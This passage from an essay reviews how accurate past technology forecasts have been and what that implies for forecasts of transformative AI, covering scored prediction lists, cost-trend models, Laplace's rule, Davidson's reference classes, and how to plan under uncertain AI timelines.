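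Luu concluded that good forecasters know a field in detail and learn from their errors, while poor ones apply one big idea to every subject. This is plausible and, as he notes, resembles what the psychologist Philip Tetlock found about political forecasters. But he admits that choosing the good forecasters from memory could bias the comparison. It may also matter that the experts on his list were making predictions about their own industry, which is easier than predicting the future of mankind.

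The best scores for long-range forecasts come from military research. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) rates the accuracy of several authors' 1990s forecasts about the year 2020 as "respectably high". One of the paper's two researchers puts it at about 70 to 80 percent in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, published by War on the Rocks. The paper came out two years before 2020, so some of the scoring must have depended on what the researchers expected to happen by then.

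| Scored by | Whose forecasts | Share judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Albright | Kahn and Wiener | About 45 percent |
| Leech and Arb Research | Asimov | About 50 percent |
| Arb Research | Clarke | About 50 percent |
| Arb Research | Heinlein | About 35 percent |
| Luu | Kurzweil | 7 percent |
| Luu | Kaku | 3 percent |
| Luu | Dixon | 10 percent |
| Luu | Yegge | 50 percent |
| Luu | Bryan Caplan, an economist | 100 percent |
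| War on the Rocks | Military forecasters of the 1990s | 70 to 80 percent |

### What a hit rate leaves out

Caplan's perfect score is the easiest to explain, because he looks for people who have made rash predictions and bets against them. He usually only has to predict that something dramatic will not happen. Anyone can get a high score by choosing easy questions, and Muehlhauser found that almost no study of long-range forecasts corrects well for this. Ideally, we would compare the forecasts with other people's answers to the same questions, given at the same time. Nobody in 1967 asked a group of ordinary engineers which of Kahn and Wiener's innovations would arrive by 2000, so we can't tell whether 45 percent was better or worse than engineers would have done.

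People who score forecasts also disagree about what the forecasts meant. Kurzweil's admirers say he was 86 percent accurate, counting 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as "essentially correct", meaning a year or two off. When Luu checked the list that one of them cited, he got 7 percent. A gap that large must come from one side reading the predictions very generously, the other reading them very strictly, or both.

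Luu thinks Kurzweil also overstates facts. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. At that rate, people's remaining life expectancy would increase as they aged. According to Luu, life expectancy was actually growing by 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date from 2011 to 2029, which was 13 years away instead of the original ten.

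Arb's scorers had the same trouble with Heinlein, who wrote in 1949 that interplanetary travel was waiting at your front door, cash on delivery. They counted this as a failed prediction of commercial trips to other planets, but a reader thought Heinlein meant only that the technology would be ready once somebody paid for it. Arb also at first scored as correct Heinlein's prediction that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft, because planes now have autopilots. Arb agreed to change the score after the reader objected that an autopilot is not a central brain.

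Muehlhauser gives a worse example from 1964, a forecast that a central store of data "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of users, the forecast came true early in that period, but if it means billions, the forecast failed. By contrast, no panel of experts is needed to judge a 1980 prediction that world population would grow by 55 percent, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure for 2000 was about 6.1 billion, so the prediction was roughly 4 percent too high.

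However, these scores only cover inventions that somebody predicted, which is their biggest limitation for judging the horse argument. A forecaster could get 45 items out of 100 right and still miss the most important invention of the century, and the argument is about surprises of that kind. To measure them, a researcher would have to list important inventions without regard to the forecasts, then look for earlier predictions of each. Clarke's lists of expected and unexpected inventions were an informal attempt at this.

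The scored lists refute the claim that people never foresee what kind of technology is coming. In 1967 Kahn and Wiener named satellites that would broadcast directly to homes, and in 1964 Asimov described reading on a telephone. Both forecasts looked decades ahead, though they extended existing technologies.

### Whether something will happen and when

A larger study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), separates forecasts of what technology will arrive from forecasts of when. It tested nine features of a forecast and found that only two affected accuracy. Forecasts made with numerical methods were more accurate than those based on judgment, and forecasts for the near future were more accurate than those for the distant future.

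New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a project for the US Department of Defense in which analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. Of these, 2,092 were specific enough to assess, and the analysts verified 1,055 by comparing them with 2,016 later documents. About half of the assessable forecasts therefore have no verdict, and these may differ from the rest because it is easier to find evidence that an invention arrived than that it did not.

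Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. An expert knows which ideas are workable and who is trying to build them, but the date also depends on budgets, customers and regulators. A trend in past prices or sales partly reflects all of these, even if the forecaster understands none of them.

They also found that forecasters overestimated how long something would take about as often as they underestimated it. Adding ten years to every forecast in this sample would have made many of them worse, although people who discount forecasts of new technology often assume that the date will slip. Computers and robots were again easier to predict than other technologies, but the reason was not clear from the data.

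The analysts compared the forecasts with a theoretical random guess, and New Space Economy reports that six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better. Muehlhauser is unconvinced by the comparison because it is hard to say what a random guess would be for a question such as whether laser weapons will arrive by 1995. He valued the researchers' openness about their methods enough to commission a follow-up on long-range forecasts, but found those results hard to learn from too.

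### Forecasting how cheap something will get

Forecasters do best with a technology that already exists and has a record of prices. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied how well someone could have predicted the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, beer and polyester. They used a general form of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In their version, each technology's cost falls by a roughly constant percentage per year, and that percentage differs between technologies.

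They treated each year's change as an average trend plus a random shock. For the logarithm of the cost,

next year's value = this year's value + trend + shock.

A forecaster estimates the trend from past changes and extends it. Because shocks add up instead of canceling out, a bad year shifts all later costs, and the forecast gets less reliable the further ahead it looks. Farmer and Lafond worked out how fast this happens. Let *K* be the estimated size of a typical yearly shock, *m* the number of past yearly changes the forecaster has, and *t* how many years ahead she is looking. The average squared error, measured in units of *K*, is then

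((*m* − 1) / (*m* − 3)) × (*t* + *t*² / *m*).

The *t* term inside the bracket comes from future shocks, so no amount of data can remove it. The *t*²/*m* term comes from errors in estimating the trend, and it shrinks as the record gets longer.

Suppose a product costs 100 dollars, its logarithmic cost has fallen by 0.1 a year (a little under 10 percent), its typical shock is also 0.1, and the forecaster has 30 past changes to work from. The formula gives these forecasts:

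| Years ahead | Middle forecast | Range within one typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 dollars | 81 to 101 dollars |
| 5 | 61 dollars | 47 to 78 dollars |
| 10 | 37 dollars | 25 to 54 dollars |
| 20 | 14 dollars | 7 to 25 dollars |

After twenty years the top of the range is more than three times the bottom, but the forecaster can still say with some confidence that the product will be much cheaper. If the forecaster had only five past changes to work from, the ten-year range would widen to between 17 and 80 dollars.

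Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making forecasts from each date in the past, using only the five most recent changes up to that date. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. Once they allowed for the way costs tend to have runs of good and bad years, the errors grew with the length of the forecast about as the formula predicted, and one curve described the errors for very different technologies.

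They used solar panels as an example. A watt of solar capacity cost 256 dollars in 1956, or about 1,910 dollars in 2013 money, and 82 cents in 2013. They estimated a roughly 5 percent chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They could also estimate the chance that solar power would be cheaper than a rival by a given year. A similar record for tractors would have helped a farmer in 1920 judge whether they would replace his horses.

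Farmer and Lafond's results apply only to technologies that were clearly improving. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs showed no significant fall, including crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity. Experts had expected nuclear power to get steadily cheaper, and for several decades their forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. The technologies that improved fastest also had the largest shocks, so their prices are the hardest to predict.

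Forecasters can also use Wright's law, which ties the cost of a product to how many units people have made so far. In principle this should work better because it uses more information. But the forecaster has to know how many units people will make in future. The errors of the two methods are also highly correlated, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

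Price trends can't be used to predict a new kind of technology, because there are no prices to extend until the first one goes on sale. They also don't show what people will do with a product once it is cheap. For example, correctly predicting what a transistor would cost in 2010 would not have been enough to predict social media.

### Why effects are harder

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what had happened since. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

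Wise found that technical experts did only slightly better than other people, if at all, and that expertise in the particular field made no difference. This conflicts with Luu's view that accurate forecasting depends on detailed knowledge, though the two studied very different groups. Wise also found that predictions of no change were right about as often as predictions of change.

People sometimes mispredict an invention's effects because they forget to ask whether anyone will want it. Kay notes that automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible by the 1990s but that shoppers did not want them. An engineer could have correctly predicted the technology and still have been wrong about how people would shop.

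*The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum sent to President Lyndon Johnson in 1964, is a well-documented example of a wrong forecast about a technology's effects. Its signers included the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the chemist Linus Pauling. They expected one of the three revolutions, "cybernation" (the combination of computers with automatic machines), to end full employment. They wanted the government to prepare for a society in which most people either had no job in the usual sense or did socially valuable work that the market would not pay for.

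The signers were right that computers and automatic machines would spread through American factories and offices, but they were wrong about jobs. Unemployment in the United States fell from about 5 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969. Free Systems' *The Cybernation Revolution*, a newsletter article on the memorandum, calls the signers "SUPER wrong" and notes that their proposals closely resemble what people at AI companies now discuss.

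The newsletter's writer nevertheless feels that this time is different, mainly because coding agents, AI programs that write software on their own, have astonished him. That is weak evidence, since the signers of 1964 presumably felt something similar about computers. But their failed forecast is also only one case, and we can't tell from the unemployment rate of 1969 whether people would still find other work if machines became better at nearly everything.

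### Forecasts of AI

People who distrust forecasts of AGI often say that AI researchers have been promising it for seventy years. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the early forecasts to their sources and found the claim partly true. Forecasts were most optimistic from 1956 to about 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years.

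I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, thought that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "explosion" of progress. His dates show how such a forecast can slip. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and by 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 date.

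Other famous examples are less clear. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage he said people would keep their advantage in jobs that involve rough terrain, loosely defined problems or face-to-face service, so he may not have meant anything like AGI. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and the article contains many other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing".

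A 1972 survey gives a better idea of what the whole field thought. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27 percent said within twenty years and 32 percent said between twenty and fifty, so a majority expected it by 2022, which was too early. Another 42 percent said it would take more than fifty years. After about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The AI boom of the early 1980s mostly involved programs for narrow commercial tasks, one of which saved a computer company an estimated 40 million dollars a year.

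Nearly all of these errors were about dates. More recent forecasters have predicted some advances too early and others too late. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. Both groups underestimated the progress. The median expert predicted that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students, in 2030, and the median superforecaster predicted 2035. AI systems reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

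AI 2027 predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. When its authors graded the scenario against that year's events, they roughly estimated that the things they could measure had moved at about two thirds of the predicted pace.

The superforecasters' error on the gold medal was much larger than the error in AI 2027. At two thirds of the predicted pace, something that AI 2027 put two years away would take three. The superforecasters of 2022 put the gold medal thirteen years away, and it took three. People quote the medal because it is an especially striking case, so it should not be treated as typical of the superforecasters' predictions. But a critic who cites the slow start of AI 2027 as proof that forecasters always exaggerate leaves out those who underestimated progress.

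A forecaster could also underestimate a system's benchmark scores while overestimating its practical effects. A system that solves Olympiad problems, for example, does not automatically change how an insurance company works.

Users of the forecasting site Metaculus also predict when a "weakly general" AI will exist, and their median date moved later between 2025 and 2026. The question requires a single system to pass several specified tests, including an old video game and a version of the Turing test modeled on a competition that no longer takes place. The date can therefore move later because nobody has run the tests, even if AI has not disappointed the forecasters. Neither median has a score yet because the event has not happened.

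Most forecasts of AI's effect on the economy have not reached their target dates either. For example, Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7 percent to productivity covers the ten years to 2034.

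## How much the analogy can prove

Almost no forecasts of transformative AI have been scored yet, so people who use the horse argument judge these forecasts by much older cases. Even if nobody foresaw farming, horse transport or industry, we still need to know how strongly three surprises out of three should lead us to expect a fourth.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for this. He asked how sure you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that you start out treating every possible chance of a sunrise as equally likely. If something has then happened in *s* out of *n* trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is

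(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With no past transitions to go on, the chance that the next one is unforeseen is 1/2. After three unforeseen transitions out of three, the chance is 4/5.

However, the horse cases don't fit the rule's assumptions. People tell the story of the horse because it is surprising, which creates a selection effect, since the cases were picked for the feature under study. If we add aircraft, computers and atomic energy, which George Cayley, Charles Babbage and H. G. Wells foresaw in broad terms, three of the six cases are surprises and the rule gives 1/2. This longer list is just as selective, so 1/2 is no better founded than 4/5. Nobody can make a fairer count for prehistory, because no forecasts survive from it.

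The three cases are also not independent. Herders who already kept sheep and cattle had a model for keeping horses, and industry developed in societies that depended on farming for food. As far as anyone knows, hardly anybody tried to forecast technology before the industrial revolution. If that explains why all three advances were unforeseen, together they are little more evidence than a single case. After one surprise in one case, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 2/3 chance that the next advance will also be a surprise.

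Even if we accept the figure of 4/5, it doesn't indicate when the next transition will come. It is the chance that the transition will be a surprise, whether it comes in 2030 or 2630.

The figure alone doesn't show that the next transition is unlikely to be AI. A skeptic could argue that it does, because people have been predicting human-level AI for about seventy years and the next transition will probably be one that nobody foresaw. But this treats the next transition as a random draw and ignores everything else we know about AI. A villager who saw his neighbor fitting a harness to a horse would have been foolish to bet against horse-drawn carts just because big changes usually come as a surprise.

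### Whether old surprises change the odds

To lower the probability of transformative AI, past failures of foresight have to be more probable if it isn't coming than if it is. A likelihood ratio measures this. It is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is, and we use it like this:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an investor gives transformative AI a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2040. She then learns that hunters did not foresee riding and that riders did not foresee carts. They would have failed in the same way whether or not AI arrives by 2040, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her estimate stays at 30 percent.

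If the failures were half as probable if AI arrives by 2040 as if it doesn't, her odds would become 3 to 14, or about 18 percent. If they were twice as probable, her odds would become 6 to 7, or about 46 percent. But it is hard to see why what a herder imagined five thousand years ago would depend on whether engineers build AI in the next fourteen years.

Past failures could still matter indirectly, by making her trust her sources less. Suppose her estimate of 30 percent comes from expert forecasts, and without them she would have said 10 percent. If she learns that such forecasts deserve half the weight she gave them, she might end up near 20 percent. But if she would have said 50 percent without them, the same discovery would raise her estimate to about 40 percent. She could learn how much weight the forecasts deserve from scored lists of modern forecasts, but not from prehistory.

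### Being less sure of the date

Uncertainty about when AI will transform society doesn't imply that the change is a long way off, though some people conclude that it does. The invented figures below show why. Two forecasters both think there is an even chance of transformative AI by about 2045, but one is much surer of the date.

| When transformative AI arrives | Confident forecaster | Uncertain forecaster |
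|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 2 percent | 15 percent |
| 2030 to 2039 | 18 percent | 20 percent |
| 2040 to 2049 | 60 percent | 30 percent |
| 2050 to 2059 | 18 percent | 20 percent |
| 2060 or later, or never | 2 percent | 15 percent |

If the confident forecaster learns that technology is hard to predict and adopts the other column, the probability she gives to a very late arrival rises from 2 percent to 15, and so does the probability she gives to a very early one. Her probability of arrival before 2040 rises from 20 percent to 35. Whether that last probability rises or falls depends on her original forecast. Someone who had been nearly certain of arrival in 2032 would lower her probability of arrival before 2040 if she became less sure.

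The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nearly everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, because well-informed people disagree so much. He points out that even Kokotajlo, who expects AI soon, does this. Kokotajlo thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27 percent chance that it will happen by then. His median is 2030, and he gives a 10 percent chance that it will take more than about 25 years. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80 percent range runs from three to a hundred years away.

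Ord imagines a policymaker who studies Kokotajlo's figures and concludes that he has "no idea when it will happen". Ord admits that this undersells the figures, but still thinks it is a better summary than "four years". I think it undersells them a lot, because someone with no idea would not put half of the probability on the next four years.

### Carts, electricity or people

To get a probability from history, a forecaster has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases she compares the new one with. If AI belongs with carts, we should expect its effects to unfold over many centuries and to surprise everyone. If it belongs with electricity, we should expect decades of delay and then large gains, as in American factories. But some people compare AI with the arrival of humans, which gives a much darker forecast, because we would be in the position of wild horses, which had no say in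 whether people hunted them, rode them or eventually replaced them with tractors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who studies the risks of AI, argued about such comparisons with Hanson on a mailing list in October 2005. They discussed the "outside view", a method of predicting how a project will go from the record of similar projects while ignoring the project's own details. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) wrote that no past situation is similar enough to AI for this to work. He thought people tend to choose an analogy after deciding what it should show.

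Hanson had proposed collecting cases in which someone predicted an event and called it unlike anything before, then counting how often the event happened. Yudkowsky asked why he didn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N. He also pointed out that no ready-made list of Hanson's cases exists, so whoever compiled one would tend to remember the successes or failures that suited their thesis. Hanson (2005) replied that people are too quick to think their own case is unique, and that even a crude outside view usually beats intuition.

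Hanson's reply is good advice for someone planning a kitchen renovation, because thousands of people have renovated kitchens, but it helps less with AI. *Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) quotes someone who said that we have to rely on the outside view because nobody has seen AGI take off. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if AGI had taken off many times before. He wanted people to stop using the phrase and say what they were doing, which was often just making an analogy. He described an analogy as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and weaker similarities.

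One reviewer thought a ban went too far, because remembering to take an outside view had often improved their judgments. Another reader agreed that calling Hanson's argument from growth modes an outside view made it sound stronger than it was.

The dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* shows how an inference from past cases gets weaker as the new case differs more from them. If you have watched many people sleep, you can predict fairly well how long another person will sleep. You should be less sure about a cat, and much less sure about death. Another speaker replies that a poor estimate may still be the best available. That is true, but a forecaster with only poor comparisons should be very unsure of the result.

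A rough test of the analogy is whether AI differs from carts, motors and tractors more than they differ from one another. It probably does, since none of those could think for its owner. But the comparison with humans also has problems, because it rests on a single case and because humans evolved, whereas companies build AI and sell it to customers.

Whether AI belongs with electricity or with humans depends on whether it will remain a tool that people direct, and we can't settle that by counting cases. Someone who already believes AI will remain a tool can choose electricity as the comparison, and its history will then seem to support her belief.

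### Four reference classes and a formula

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson tried to estimate when AGI would arrive without looking at how AI works. He started with Laplace's rule, counting each year since AI research began in 1956 as a failed trial. After 64 failures, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20 percent chance by 2036.

He did not trust this number, partly because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50 percent chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. The result also depends on the length chosen for each trial. If each trial lasts two years, the chance within ten years drops to 83 percent, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99 percent.

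Davidson's solution was to choose a much lower chance for the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, then after *n* years of failure the chance for the next year is

1 / (*N* + *n*).

With *N* at 300, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364. So someone who expected AGI to take a long time has learned little from its absence so far, and the estimate depends almost entirely on *N*. Davidson used four reference classes to choose *N*. The last column below follows from his formula, assuming no AGI by the end of 2020.

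| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious field set out to build | 1/300, or 1/50 if one is optimistic | 4 percent, or 12 percent |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 9 percent |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8 percent |
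| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6 percent |

Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak. The conjectures have the best data but the least resemblance to AGI. The class he finds most relevant includes 11 scientific and technical efforts, which took a median of 75 years, but all of them succeeded. He tried to adjust for this selection effect. His reviewers suggested a less flattering class, ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation, cheap gold from lead and flying to the Moon. (Only one of these has come true so far.)

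A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a post that explains the method, objected more fundamentally that AI research has no clear "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability. The reply was that Davidson relaxes the assumption of a constant chance per trial, and that most of the result comes from the first-year chance and the reference classes behind it. I think the reply is right, but it means the formula mainly turns a judgment about which past cases matter into a percentage.

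### What the riders lacked

AI's future should also be easier to foresee than the cart's was, because AI researchers said at the start what they wanted to build. The proposal for the 1956 conference at Dartmouth College was based on the assumption that every feature of intelligence could be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. A stated goal makes it less likely that the field will produce an unexpected kind of technology, though it doesn't guarantee that researchers will reach the goal.

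People can also measure what goes into AI. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4 percent to 8 percent when he counts growth in the number of AI researchers instead of years. It rises to 15 percent when he counts computing power, partly because he then gives weight to a later starting date. Both were growing fast, so a large share of all the research and computing ever devoted to AI would fall in the next few years. His overall estimate, which combines several versions, is 8 percent, with a range from 1 to 18 percent.

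People can't measure how much progress is enough to count as AGI. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can plan sensibly for walking into it, but they may disagree about whether they are inside once the mist begins to thicken. So two people could agree on every measurement of AI and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived.

Forecasters also publish their estimates and revise them. According to Ord, Kokotajlo has moved his dates later since 2023, while Ege Erdil, who expects AI to take longer, has moved his earlier. Ord also says that over five years, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI fell from about 50 years away to about 5. The forecasters were clearly learning, but an accurate forecast would have fallen only from 50 years to 45 in that time, so at least one of those averages was far off.

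All this makes it easier to foresee what kind of technology AI will be, and perhaps when it will arrive. But its effects may be harder to foresee than those of any earlier technology, because AI might itself invent things. Printing and computers helped people to invent, but people still had the ideas. If AI systems come to do most research, their largest effects will depend on what those systems discover, and perhaps on choices that no person would make.

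### Who has to prove what

Many people think that predicting transformative AI this century requires extraordinarily good evidence. Karnofsky says in *Forecasting transformative AI* that this was his first reaction. He gave transformative AI more than a 10 percent chance by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

Karnofsky treats the feeling that a claim is "too wild" as a judgment about its starting probability. If a founder says their startup will be the next Google, we can point out that almost none of the millions of startups become Google, and then ask what makes this one different.

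Karnofsky does the same with his own claim that this may be the most important century in history, which he gives a 15 to 30 percent chance of being true. People have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is as long as our past, a randomly chosen century has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. After considering how recently civilization began and how long it might last, he arrives at about 1 in 1,000. He admits that this is about a hundred times lower than his own estimate.

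To get from 1 in 1,000 to between 15 and 30 percent, Karnofsky needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430. Everyday evidence can be stronger than that. If a newspaper names the winner of a lottery, we rightly believe it, although the odds against that person were millions to one. The evidence about AI is much less direct. Karnofsky points out that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all of history before them, and that serious work on AI is less than a century old. These facts show that we live in an unusual time, but not that AI will transform it. He also discloses that three of his four main lines of argument rely on reports from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run.

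He warns against overly general standards of proof. Some people will presumably live in the most important century, so we should distrust any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. Someone who dismisses every bold forecast because most have failed would also have dismissed a correct forecast of the industrial revolution. It is no better to assume that one's own generation lives at the turning point of history, because if every generation assumed this, nearly all of them would be wrong.

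People who give very low probabilities also need to justify them. Davidson found that, in his framework, a chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent would mostly have to come from an expectation, formed before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. Evidence his framework leaves out, such as a good reason to think that current methods are far from AGI, could also support a probability that low, but the surprises in the history of the horse are not evidence of that kind.

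### Acting without a date

Ord argues that ministers who hear that AI's arrival date is uncertain can't just choose whichever date suits them. In his example, a mayor who learns that a nearby volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year can't simply decide to believe that it won't. He also thinks ministers can't wait for certainty, because certainty probably won't come until it is too late to do much.

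Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive can justify a precaution that a confident forecast would not. Suppose a precaution costs 1 million dollars and saves 20 million if transformative AI arrives before 2030. It is worth buying if the chance of arrival before 2030 is above 5 percent. The confident forecaster in the table puts that chance at 2 percent and should not buy it, but the uncertain forecaster puts it at 15 percent and should.

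That calculation works only if people know what the precaution will do, which is doubtful if AI's effects are unpredictable too. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, see no reason, for example, to expect McDonald's to keep a pledge to buy cage-free eggs, or even to exist, after AI has transformed the economy. They recommend counting most projects' effects after that point as roughly zero, unless there is a specific reason to think the effects will last.

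For the years before that point, they suggest a yearly discount, perhaps simply 10 percent, for the chance that a project has become obsolete. At that rate, a reform that would otherwise help hens equally every year forever is worth only ten years of help.

They also reject the argument that a tiny chance of improving a vast future outweighs everything else. In their view, most attempts to influence a transformed world are about as likely to do harm as good, so multiplying by the size of the future doesn't strengthen the case for them. This seems right when nobody can tell whether an effect will be good or bad, but the objection doesn't apply to someone who has good reason to expect a small benefit.

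Dickens got a similar objection when he told animal advocates that they underestimate how strange the future will be. The commenter JamesÖz agreed that they probably do, but doubted that this should change much about how they spend their money. He reasoned that if the future is that strange, they can probably do little about it now, so most of their influence lies in futures where AI arrives late or has less effect. Another commenter, Chris Leong, said it takes a further argument to show that the strangeness will affect what advocates should do.

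Dickens had conceded that leaving AI out of one's plans can be reasonable, but he also argued that even if AI had a 90 percent chance of treating animals well by default, raising that to 91 percent could be worthwhile. This is true if somebody knows how to raise it, which JamesÖz doubted. Dickens tentatively favors campaigning for a pause in AI development as a precaution, because he thinks researchers are far from knowing how to make advanced AI safe.

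Near-term work can include projects that take several years to have an effect. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and he gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80 percent of its original value. If it was several times better than his next best project, it is still his best option.

JamesÖz also supported building flexible capacity, so that advocates can respond quickly when they know more. A charity might keep some money in reserve, or hire people who can move from egg pledges to AI policy within a few months. This is attractive when both the date and the effects are uncertain, because it does not depend on guessing either correctly. But money kept in reserve does nothing for the hens that are in cages now.
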